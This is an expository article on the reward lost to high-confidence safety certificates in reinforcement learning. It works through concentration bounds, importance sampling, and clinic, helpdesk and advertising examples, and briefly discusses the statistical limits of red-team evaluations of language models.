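# The performance price of high-confidence safety guarantees in reinforcement learning

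## What a safety certificate is and where its cost comes from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from the results of its own actions. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Reinforcement learning can be used to choose which advertisement a website visitor sees, or how much insulin a person with diabetes injects before a meal. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, or with what probability to take each action. A policy's return is the total reward it earns on average over one episode, such as one website visit or one day of treatment.

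A newly learned policy may be worse than the one already in use, and trying it out in medicine or finance can harm patients or lose money. Researchers have therefore developed tests that evaluate a new policy using records of the old one. Much of the vocabulary comes from Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015). A policy that passes such a test has a safety certificate, which states at a chosen level of confidence that the policy stays within a specified limit. But a strict test on limited data also rejects policies that are in fact safe, and the price of certification is the reward those policies would have earned.

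### What the certificate guarantees

Suppose a software helpdesk uses a program that answers each request with one of two fixes. Fix A solves the problem 40% of the time and fix B 60%, but nobody at the helpdesk knows these figures. The program suggests A 90% of the time and B 10%. If each solved problem earns a reward of 1, the program's true return is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. This program is the baseline policy, which stays in place unless a better policy passes the safety test. An engineer proposes a candidate policy that always suggests B, which has a true return of 0.60.

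The guarantee concerns the procedure that decides between the two:

Pr(the procedure deploys an unsafe policy) ≤ δ

The user picks the failure probability δ, often 0.05, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. The randomness comes from the data. If the helpdesk could collect fresh records many times and run the procedure on each set, it would deploy an unsafe policy in at most a fraction δ of the runs.

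The guarantee does not mean that a policy which has passed is good with 95% confidence. Thomas gives the example of a procedure that ignores the data, keeps the baseline with probability 1 − δ and otherwise deploys some new policy. At δ = 0.05 it deploys a new policy in about 50 of 1,000 runs, and the guarantee holds even if all 50 are bad. A procedure that never changes the baseline also satisfies the definition, but it gives up all possible improvement.

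Conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, gives a stronger guarantee that, with high probability, it will find an improvement whenever the current policy is far enough from the best one. When Thomas tried it on a small grid maze, it needed more episodes to change the policy once than Thomas's own tests needed to get close to the optimum.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines an unsafe policy as one whose return is below a floor that the user sets, normally an estimate of the baseline's return. The certificate therefore covers the same quantity that the system is trying to increase. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) uses a separate quantity, g, to measure undesirable behaviour. Its algorithms, which it calls Seldonian,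 maximise an objective subject to the condition Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. For insulin dosing, g is the new policy's expected amount of dangerously low blood sugar minus the old policy's.

A certificate on the return doesn't cover harms that the reward leaves out, and a certificate on harm alone allows a policy that earns less than the baseline. If a user wants both guarantees, the data must support two bounds instead of one, which affects how much performance is lost.

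### The standard procedure

The algorithm starts with records from the baseline or several older policies and divides them at random, typically one fifth for searching and four fifths for testing. It uses the smaller part to find a promising candidate. On the larger part, it estimates how well that single candidate would perform and subtracts a safety allowance, the margin, to get a lower confidence bound. The candidate passes the safety test and goes into use if this bound exceeds the limit; otherwise the algorithm reports No Solution Found and the baseline stays. When the limit applies to a harm, the algorithm adds the margin instead, and the resulting upper bound must be below the limit. The fallback rate is the share of runs that keep the baseline.

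Choosing a policy on one part of the data and testing it on another protects the guarantee. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) illustrates the danger of reusing data with a coach who asks each archer for one trial shot and sends the archer with the best shot to a competition. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and take a good archer's place. Similarly, a policy that an algorithm picked because it looked best on certain records may have looked best by luck, and testing it on the same records cannot reveal this. If twenty unsafe candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing the test, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Testing only the chosen candidate on fresh records brings the chance of a false certificate back to 5%, however many candidates the search went through.

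The certified set contains the policies that would pass the safety test on the data at hand. It can include unsafe policies and leave out safe ones. The failure probability limits how often the procedure picks an unsafe policy from the set, but there is no limit on how many safe policies the set leaves out.

Since the test is pass or fail, a good search looks for a candidate that will pass. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses the search data to predict each candidate's lower bound on the test data. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted bound is high enough, or the one whose bound comes closest if none qualify. In 2017 Thomas and colleagues made the prediction deliberately pessimistic by using a margin √2 times the one in the real test, because a candidate that is only narrowly predicted to pass often fails. The method certifies policies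 that its own search produces, and as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out, it cannot regulate a policy that another algorithm has already trained.

### The price of certification

Write J(π) for the return of a policy π. Let π* be the best policy that truly respects the limit, and π_out whatever the procedure leaves in use, which varies with the data. Then

price = J(π*) − E[J(π_out)]

where E is the average over possible data sets. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so reward that only an unsafe policy could earn is no part of the price. If f is the fallback rate, J₀ the baseline's return and J_c the average return of the candidates that pass, the price splits exactly:

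price = f × (J(π*) − J₀) + (1 − f) × (J(π*) − J_c)

The left-hand term is the fallback loss, the performance lost by keeping the baseline when a better policy was safe. The right-hand term is mostly the performance lost when the search picks a modest candidate in order to pass the safety test.

Thomas and colleagues deliberately made one version of their 2015 algorithm conservative. It considers only mixtures of the old policy and a new one, with a mixing weight that limits how far any probability can move. With a weight of one half, the helpdesk could raise fix B from 10% of requests to at most 55%, for a return of 0.51 when 0.60 is possible. The limit prevents overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in a small data set for real ones, but it also lowers the best achievable return. Only part of this loss comes from certification, because any learner with limited data chooses imperfectly.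 The test makes this worse by reserving four fifths of the records.

Time adds a third loss when the records do not yet exist. If the baseline must run for n episodes before a test is possible, out of N episodes in all, then

total loss = n × (J(π*) − J₀) + (N − n) × price

Suppose the helpdesk's procedure keeps the baseline in 40% of runs and the candidates that pass average 0.52. The expected loss after the test is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.12 solved problems per request. If the helpdesk handles 10,000 requests and uses the first 1,000 to collect data, the total expected loss is 180 + 1,080 = 1,260 solved problems. A helpdesk that already had 1,000 records would avoid the loss from waiting to collect them.

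### Four ways to compute a margin

An inequality that limits how far a sample average can lie from the true average, with a stated probability, is a concentration bound. The best known is Hoeffding's, from 1963. For n independent measurements between 0 and 1, the true average lies below the sample average by no more than

margin = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 measurements the margin is 0.039 at δ = 0.05 and 0.059 at δ = 0.001. A candidate with an estimated return of 0.45 would pass against a limit of 0.40 at the looser setting and fail at the stricter one.

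Hoeffding's margin takes no account of how much the measurements vary. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, complained that this leaves a "uniformly blurred view" of the options, and proved a bound that uses the observed variance V:

margin = √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

This empirical Bernstein margin is smaller than Hoeffding's when the measurements cluster closely together. For 1,000 measurements at δ = 0.05 and a variance of 0.01, it is 0.017, less than half of Hoeffding's. At a variance of 0.25, close to the largest possible for numbers between 0 and 1, it is 0.052, which is larger than Hoeffding's.

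Both bounds are exact: they hold for every distribution within the stated range. Student's t-test drops that generality. It treats the sample average as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples, and with s for the observed standard deviation its margin is

margin = t × s / √n

where t, taken from a standard table, is about 1.65 at δ = 0.05 and large n. In the same two cases the margins are 0.005 and 0.026. The bootstrap replaces the normal curve with the data. A computer draws a new sample of n from the existing measurements, with repetition allowed, takes its average, and does this 2,000 times, say. Then

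lower bound = the (δ × 2,000)th smallest of the 2,000 averages

which at δ = 0.05 is the 100th. The common BCa variant shifts that position to correct for bias and skew.

The tighter margins are less rigorous, since the real error rate is only approximately δ. Thomas tested this by using each method to compute 95% lower bounds on a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, in a million trials with samples of 5 to 2,000. The exact bounds were never wrong, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% as they grew, while the bootstrap's was slightly above 5%. These results are reassuring for a lower bound on return, but the same skew makes an upper bound on harm less reliable. A small sample that misses the rare large harms has both a low average and a low variance, so a t-test will certify too readily.

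In practice most researchers accept the approximation. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes strict intervals as usually too pessimistic. Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2017 that exact algorithms might need an impractical amount of data on some problems, and they called versions with approximate bounds quasi-Seldonian. An earlier term for the same compromise, from 2015, is semi-safe. Even an exact bound also depends on the future resembling the records, so if customers or patients change, any guarantee becomes approximate.

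### Judging a policy from another policy's records

So far the measurements have come from the candidate policy. The standard procedure takes them from the baseline policy instead, and usually uses importance sampling to convert them into an estimate for the candidate. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded reward by the probability of its action under the candidate, divided by the probability under the baseline, and averages the results.

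Suppose the helpdesk has 1,000 records. Fix A was used in 900 of them and succeeded in 360, and fix B was used in 100 and succeeded in 60. The candidate suggests each fix half the time, so an A record gets the weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a B record gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The estimate is (360 × 0.56 + 60 × 5)/1,000 = 0.50, which is right, since 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. For a candidate that always suggests B, the weights are 0 and 10, and the estimate is 60 × 10/1,000 = 0.60, which is B's success rate.

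These data are typical, but the estimate can vary widely from one data set to the next. For the candidate that always suggests B, the estimate depends only on the 100 or so B records, and each success among them adds 0.01. A single weighted record has a standard deviation of 2.4, compared with 0.5 if the helpdesk ran the candidate and counted successes. For the half-and-half candidate, the standard deviation of a weighted record is 1.2. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) notes that the variance is high especially where the old policy gave an action a small probability. Weighting also raises the largest possible reward to 10, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion, from 0.039 to 0.39.

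The table shows how this affects the candidate that always suggests B when 1,000 test records come from the baseline and δ is 0.05. The candidate's true advantage is 0.18 in every row. The fallback rates are calculated from the binomial distribution of the number of B successes.

| Bound | Margin on typical data | Fallback rate | Price per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.39 | over 99% | 0.18 |
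| Empirical Bernstein | 0.29 | about 95% | 0.17 |
| Student's t | 0.12 | about 19% | 0.03 |

Hoeffding's bound would need about 4,600 records for an even chance of passing the candidate, and the t-test about 470. If the helpdesk had run the candidate itself on 1,000 requests, even Hoeffding's bound would have passed it easily, with a lower bound of about 0.56 against the required 0.42, but the test is meant to avoid running an uncertified policy.

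In this example a bold candidate does better, because each request is a separate episode and the gain from moving further from the old policy exceeds the added noise. With long episodes the noise outweighs the gain. The weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its actions, so Thomas bounds it by the largest single ratio raised to the power of the episode's length. If a helpdesk episode consists of ten requests, the largest possible weight is 10¹⁰ for a candidate that always suggests B and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for a timid one that raises B from 10% to 20%. The average squared weight, which governs the variance, is 10¹⁰ for the bold candidate and 2.9 for the timid one. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) includes this quantity in its bound, expressed through the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between distributions, so that the algorithm trades estimated return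 against distance from the old policy. A timid candidate is therefore often the rational choice when episodes are long, and the reward it gives up is part of the performance lost to the safety guarantee.

Better statistical methods recover some of the loss. Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return at a threshold, which they choose using a twentieth of the data. Because returns are never negative in their setup, capping can only lower the estimate, so the lower bound stays valid. The margin then depends on the threshold instead of the enormous worst-case weight. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This introduces a small bias, but in Thomas's experiments it typically reduced the squared error by several orders of magnitude. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) learned a model of the environment and bootstrapped from it, which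 used data far more efficiently than importance sampling on two test problems, again with approximate confidence.

### Four sources of the price

Testing more than one candidate on the same records also widens the margin. The union bound is the rule that the chance of at least one error in k tests is at most the sum of their error chances. Two tests at δ can therefore go wrong with probability up to 2δ, and the remedy is to run each of k tests at δ/k. For measurements between 0 and b, Hoeffding's margin becomes

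margin = b × √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) )

The same rule covers several limits on one candidate and, with refinements, repeated tests of one candidate as data arrive. It works well for a finite list of policies, and *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) suggests using it to choose from such a list. An infinite class of policies needs bounds that hold for the worst policy in the class. These bounds are conservative, which is a good reason to split the data and test once.

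The formula contains the four sources of performance loss that the cases will separate. The first is the confidence level, set by δ, together with the number of tests, k. The second is the amount of data, n. The third is the kind of data, which affects b because importance weights increase it. The fourth is the looseness of the bound, which comes from using this formula instead of a tighter one.

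These factors differ greatly in how much they widen the margin. With one test, 1,000 measurements between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.039. Making δ fifty times smaller raises it to 0.059, and running a hundred tests instead of one raises it to 0.062. Setting aside a fifth of the data for the search raises it only to 0.043, while having just a quarter of the data raises it to 0.077. If the records come from a baseline that took the candidate's action one time in ten, the margin is 0.39. The effects of δ and k are small because they enter through a logarithm, whereas the margin grows in proportion to b. Whether a wider margin reduces reward depends on the candidate's lead over the limit. With a margin of 0.06, a candidate with a lead of 0.18 almost always passes, and one with a lead of 0.05 usually fails.

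## A worked calculation: how the confidence level sets the reward lost

Suppose a clinic has two treatments for the same illness. The ambitious one earns a reward of 1 per patient and seriously harms 9% of patients, while the default earns 0 and harms 1%. A policy gives the ambitious treatment with probability a, so its average reward is a and its harm rate is

h(a) = 0.01 + 0.08a

The clinic accepts a harm rate of at most 5%, so a = 0.5 is the best safe policy, but the clinic does not know the harm rates. Its baseline gives everyone the default. Before changing its policy, it runs one candidate on 1,000 fresh cases, counts the harms and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm rate. The candidate passes if that bound is 5% or lower.

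### What each bound certifies

This calculation assumes for now that the data are typical, meaning the observed harm rate equals the true one. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 cases at δ = 0.05 is 0.039, so a candidate needs an observed harm rate of about 0.011 to pass. That means a = 0.02, and the clinic loses nearly all of the 0.5 it could have earned.

Hoeffding's margin ignores variance, and a rare event varies little. A yes-or-no event with probability h has a standard deviation of √(h(1 − h)), which is 0.5 when h is one half and 0.22 when h is 0.05. A normal approximation uses this smaller spread:

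margin = z × √( h(1 − h) / n )

At δ = 0.05, z is 1.645 and the largest a that passes is 0.37. At δ = 0.001, z is 3.09 and the largest a is 0.28. If the clinic uses the union bound to divide δ = 0.05 among 1,000 candidates, each test uses δ = 0.00005, so z is 3.89 and the largest a is 0.24.

These figures are somewhat too good, because the normal curve describes the tails of a rare event badly. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give an extreme case in which most of the expected reward came from one rare outcome. With 500 samples, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 39% of the time. For probabilities they recommend the bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If k harms occur in n cases,

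upper bound = the harm rate p at which Pr(k or fewer harms in n cases) = δ

Software computes the exact upper bound on the harm rate, given k harms in n cases, as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, a candidate passes with up to 38 harms, because a policy harming exactly 5% of patients would have 38 or fewer harms 4.3% of the time. It would have 39 or fewer 6.0% of the time, but the normal formula still passes a candidate with 39. The error grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 0.00005, the normal formula passes candidates with up to 29 harms, and the true chance of certifying a policy just over the limit is about fourteen times what the clinic allowed.

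The table gives the largest a that passes on typical data.

| Bound | Cases | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 | δ = 0.05 shared among 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,000 | 0.02 | none | none |
| Normal approximation | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Hoeffding | 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Normal approximation | 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
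| Clopper–Pearson | 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

At δ = 0.05, switching from Hoeffding's bound to Clopper–Pearson helps as much as collecting ten times the data, though the gain is smaller when harm is common. Budde and colleagues calculate that estimating a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 samples with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, so it never does worse.

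For quantities that are not yes-or-no, the clinic would need a different bound, and the choice of bound matters even more. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal safely. Its average reward over 10,000 episodes was 21.7, but Hoeffding's lower bound on that average was −278. The margin of 300 implies that the reward could range over about 20,000, though the robot's actual rewards covered only a tiny part of that range.

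### From margin to lost reward

In the clinic, each extra 0.01 of harm rate buys 0.125 of reward, so a margin of 0.012 costs 0.15. The ratio 0.125/0.01 = 12.5 is the Lagrange multiplier of the harm limit, meaning the reward gained per unit of extra harm allowed. The general rule is

reward lost ≈ multiplier × margin

A simple construction shows why it should hold beyond this example. Call the distance between the limit and the harm rate of the safest policy the slack, here 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If a margin takes away 30% of the slack, the clinic can follow the best policy 70% of the time and the safest policy the other 30%. The mixture meets the tighter limit, and it gives up 30% of the difference in reward. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) uses this mixture in its proof for reinforcement learning with many steps. It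 follows that

reward lost ≤ (margin / slack) × (reward of the best policy − reward of the safest)

*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) derives the matching upper bound on the multiplier, which is the same difference in reward divided by the slack, or 0.5/0.04 = 12.5. The clinic's multiplier reaches this bound because harm increases linearly with a.

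When the relation between harm and reward is curved, the multiplier at the limit accurately predicts the reward lost only for small margins. Suppose harm were 0.01 + 0.16a², which also gives 5% at a = 0.5. The multiplier is then 6.25. Multiplying it by a margin of 0.012 gives a predicted loss of 0.075, and the true loss is 0.08. For Hoeffding's margin of 0.039, the predicted loss is 0.24 but the true loss is 0.41, because each further reduction in harm requires giving up more reward than the one before.

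The other factor in the rule, the margin, shrinks like 1/√n and grows roughly like √ln(1/δ). *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* also proves that no valid interval for a probability can have a worst-case width that shrinks faster than √(ln(1/δ)/n), so better statistical methods can improve only the constant. At ordinary confidence levels, the exact margin grows a little faster than √ln(1/δ). When δ drops from 0.05 to 0.001, the square root rises by a factor of 1.5, while the Clopper–Pearson margin rises by a factor of 1.75, from 0.012 to 0.021. The clinic's loss rises from 0.15 to 0.26. With ten times the data, the loss at δ = 0.001 falls to 0.08, which is below the original 0.15 even though δ is fifty times smaller.

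### Where the rule fails

If the margin is larger than the slack, no policy can be certified. The clinic's slack is 0.04. Hoeffding's margin is just under that at δ = 0.05 and just over it at δ = 0.04, where even the default treatment fails the test. The clinic loses little, because the last policy to pass was almost the default. But if the default were worth 0.4 per patient and the clinic had to stop treating people when nothing passed, it would lose the whole 0.4 by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.04. With no slack, no amount of data would let a policy pass. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that some slack is necessary for any method that learns from a fixed data set and is guaranteed never to break its limits.

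Records from another policy cause a different failure. Suppose the candidate gives everyone the ambitious treatment, but the clinic has never run it and has only 1,000 records from a baseline that gave that treatment to 1% of patients, about ten people. In 41% of such data sets, none of those patients suffers harm. Importance sampling gives the default records a weight of zero, so in those data sets the estimated harm rate, the estimated variance and the normal bound are all 0. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the clinic would certify the candidate at least 41% of the time, even though it harms 9% of patients. Hoeffding's bound is too strict, because the weights reach 100 and the margin is 3.9, so the candidate never passes.

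The rule also works only if harms are common enough for their count to be roughly normally distributed. When the limit is one in a thousand, a clinic with 1,000 cases and a harm rate at that limit would average about one harm, so the square-root formula no longer applies. The calculation for that case, with no harms observed, is simpler.

### The margin needed to pass

The table is based on typical data, but the number of harms varies from one test to the next. A candidate with a = 0.35 has a true harm rate of 3.8%. On average it produces 38 harms, the most the test allows, and it passes 54% of the time. A clinic that wants to pass reliably must aim for a lower harm rate, which adds a second margin below the first.

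| Candidate a | True harm rate | Chance of passing | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.2% | 30% | 0.12 |
| 0.35 | 3.8% | 54% | 0.19 |
| 0.28 | 3.2% | 86% | 0.24 |
| 0.24 | 2.9% | 95% | 0.23 |

The expected reward is a times the chance of passing, since a failed test leaves the baseline in place with a reward of 0. The best choice is about a = 0.28, which gives an expected reward of 0.24 and a loss from certification of 0.26. Of that loss, 0.22 comes from aiming for 0.28 instead of 0.5, and 0.04 comes from the 14% of tests that fail. Using the bound alone would have put the loss at 0.15. With 10,000 cases, the best choice is about a = 0.40, and the loss falls to 0.11.

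This calculation uses the true harm rates, which the clinic doesn't know. If the clinic searched with a margin √2 times the real one, as Thomas and colleagues do, it would choose a candidate of about a = 0.33, which would pass roughly two-thirds of the time.

Candidates close to the limit need far more data. *agent-risk* (2026), on testing changes to AI agents, gives a minimum that applies to any test, including tests that stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient:

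average number of cases ≥ kl(chance of passing, δ) / kl(harm rate, limit)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)) measures how easily data distinguish one probability from another. To pass 90% of the time at δ = 0.05, the clinic needs at least 580 cases on average for a candidate with a = 0.27, about 3,300 for a = 0.40 and about 13,700 for a = 0.45. Halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number.

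GS and colleagues calculate the same effect from observed failures. Certifying a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes if none fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if a hundred fail. In one of their own tests, a controller for a simulated four-legged robot failed in 464 of 10,000 episodes with noisy sensors and motors, a rate of 4.64%. The upper bound on that rate was 5.14%, so the controller failed the test. The researchers had divided δ among nine noise settings, which made each test stricter. A single test at 90% confidence would have allowed 471 failures.

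### When no harm occurs

If a policy's harm rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the bound after a clean test:

upper bound = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ) / n

At 95% confidence ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. The table shows how many clean cases a certificate needs.

| Harm rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
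|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 690,773 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of clean runs needed by 2.3, while ruling out a harm a hundred times rarer multiplies it by a hundred. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the formula to a failure rate of one in a billion, which takes about three billion clean runs at 95% confidence. It proposes proving mathematically that the program is correct on most inputs and testing only the rest. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, about three million clean runs within that thousandth are enough.

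The zero-failure test needs relatively few cases but is very hard to pass. With a limit of one harm in 1,000 patients and 2,995 cases, a policy that harms one patient in 2,000 passes only 22% of the time, though it is twice as safe as required. To pass 95% of the time, its harm rate must be about one in 58,000. A test that allows ten harms needs about 17,000 cases, and the policy that harms one patient in 2,000 then passes about 77% of the time. So for a rare harm, the clinic either tests many more cases or certifies only policies far safer than the limit.

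A small test with no failures is also weak evidence that a rare harm is absent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that ask language models for harmful output. A model that complies with one in 1,000 such prompts would still pass all 520 59% of the time. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If prompts come in families of 25 variations on a theme, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, Kaur's first-order correction divides their number by 3.4. After that correction, 2,995 prompts without a failure count as about 880 independent ones, enough to rule out a harm rate of about one in 300 or higher at 95% confidence.

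### A check on real certificates

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of arithmetic on trained policies. Their policies have to work on many related tasks, such as controlling a simulated robot whose mass and size vary. The user picks a performance threshold B, and the certificate is a lower bound on the share of all possible tasks on which the policy's average performance reaches B. The procedure runs as follows:

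1. Draw n tasks at random and run the policy m times on each.
2. For each task, compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance that is wrong with probability at most β.
3. Count the tasks whose bound falls below B.
4. Turn the count into a certificate that holds with probability 1 − δ, allowing for the possibility that some of the per-task bounds are wrong.

The experiments fixed β at 0.0001 and δ at 0.01 and used up to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. The test environments were a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots and a robot that had to visit coloured zones in a set order. The experiments used the Clopper–Pearson bound for success or failure and an empirical Bernstein bound for the walking robots' returns. Reference estimates of the true shares came from 10 million trajectories per environment. The certificates never exceeded these estimates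 and came closest to them at thresholds that nearly all tasks met. Hoeffding's bound was never the best choice for the walking robots' returns.

With these settings, the theorem gives a certified share of at most 93% for 200 tasks and 80% for 50, even if every task passes. If the policy's true performance on each task were known, the zero-failure formula would give 97.7% for 200 tasks. The theorem's figure is lower partly because it allows for a few per-task bounds being wrong, and partly because it lets the procedure choose how many wrong bounds to allow for after seeing the data. An operator who required a 95% share after 200 tasks would reject every policy, including a perfect one, however many runs each task received.

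Schnitzer and colleagues also varied the confidence parameters and found that setting β near δ/n gave close to the best certificates in every environment. The theorem's arithmetic shows the two effects β has to balance. The table uses 200 tasks, δ = 0.01 and a policy that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs on a given task.

| β | Largest share of tasks the test can certify | Success rate certified on that task |
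|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 86% | 0.876 |
| 0.0001 | 93% | 0.860 |
| 0.0000001 | 95% | 0.843 |

Making β 100,000 times smaller lowers the certified success rate by only 0.033, because β enters the calculation through a logarithm. The overall confidence level has a similarly small effect. At β = 0.0001, loosening δ from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the ceiling by about one percentage point, while increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 200 raises it by thirteen.

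## Digital advertising and Mountain Car: how often the old policy is kept

Unlike the clinic, which could run its candidate on 1,000 fresh cases, a company that wants to change how it chooses advertisements often has only records from its old method, and must use them to decide whether the new one is better. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. Adobe, whose software selects advertisements for many large websites, faced this problem in the mid-2010s. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) derived a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return that needs only an old policy's records. In their second paper that year, they used such bounds to decide when a new policy should replace the old one.

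### Capping the weighted returns

The evaluation paper first tests the bound on Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car sits in a valley and has too little power to drive straight up the hill ahead, so it must first reverse up the slope behind to gain speed. Each step before the top gives a reward of −1, and the researchers rescaled the returns to lie between 0 and 1. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 steps under a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a changed one.

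The changed policy was at most about three times as likely as the old one to take any given action. Over 20 steps, a ratio of three compounds to more than a billion, so one weighted return could in principle be that large. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest in the data was 316. A bound that has to allow for a billion is useless here. With a cap of c on each weighted return X, the truncated bound is:

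Y = min(X, c)

lower bound = average of Y − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here V is the variance of the capped values. The two subtracted terms are the empirical Bernstein margin, with c in place of the largest possible value. The theorem also allows a different cap for each record, so a company can pool records from several old policies.

A higher cap c increases the last term, while a very low one discards real return. On the Mountain Car data the best value was about 100, which makes the last term 0.009. At c = 1,000 that term would be 0.09, nearly half the estimate. The theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the values it cuts, so c has to be chosen using separate records.

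The table gives the 95% lower bounds that four methods computed from the same 100,000 episodes.

| Bound | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Largest possible weighted return | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Variance and largest possible weighted return | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Whole sample, including the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Truncated | Variance and cap | 0.154 |

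Every return is at least 0, so the two negative bounds are uninformative. Hoeffding's bound would need more than 10²¹ episodes to reach 0.154. Anderson's 1969 bound comes closest to the truncated bound, but it applies only when a single old policy produced all the records.

*High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that capping is unsafe for an upper bound. To get one, Thomas suggests subtracting each return from its maximum before applying the weights, then computing a lower bound on the result.

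On some problems, even the truncated bound stays too loose to use. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compared it with a bound that assumes similar situations have similar values. The truncated bound stayed close to zero at every sample size, while the other rose to 0.85 on the same relative scale. The paper estimates that getting a tight truncated bound can take 10 million episodes.

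### Two million visitors for a 12% gain

For the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues fitted a simulator to records from the website of a Fortune 50 company. Each episode covered one visitor and 20 choices between two groups of advertisements, with a reward of 1 for every click. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086, a gain of 12%. The truncated bound needed 2 million visitors to certify, at 95% confidence, that the new policy was better. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million visitors.

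This requirement is large mostly because the new policy is judged from the old policy's records. If the website could run the new policy itself, it would need about 11,000 visitors to get the same bound at the same confidence, by a rough calculation that treats clicks as independent. Using the old policy's records takes nearly 200 times as many.

If the company started with no records, it would lose 0.0095 clicks per visitor while it collected 2 million records, or 19,000 clicks in all. Some of the records could also be out of date by then. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day takes several days to collect that many, and companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because visitors' behaviour drifts.

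With data from 2 million visitors, the lower bound on the new policy's return was 0.077, barely above the old policy's 0.0765. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Once the new policy passes the test, the company gets its true return of 0.086, not the lower bound. The gap between the two reduces clicks only while it keeps a better policy out of use.

In a similar test with a simulator built from a Fortune 20 company's data, Thomas needed far less data, only 100,000 visitors. The old policy's click rate was 0.432%, the certified lower bound was 0.447% and the new policy's true rate was 0.496%. Episodes were half as long, so the importance weights had fewer steps to grow. Thomas also used a variant of per-step importance sampling, which weights each click only by the actions taken up to that click. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020)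 prefer the per-step form for most of their applications at Adobe because it has lower variance and is still correct on average.

### Choosing a candidate that can pass

An evaluation method must assess whatever new policy it is given. The improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues can instead use one fifth of the episodes to search for a policy that has a good chance of passing the safety test.

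The algorithm predicts a candidate's lower bound from the average and variance of the candidate's weighted returns in the search episodes, but uses the size of the test set in the formula. The test set is four times larger, so using the number of search episodes would make the margin about twice as wide, and the search would reject candidates that could pass the test.

With little data, the prediction is often wrong. If there are 50 episodes in all, the search uses ten. Some possible policies will give large weights to the luckiest of those ten episodes, so they look excellent but then fail on the other 40.

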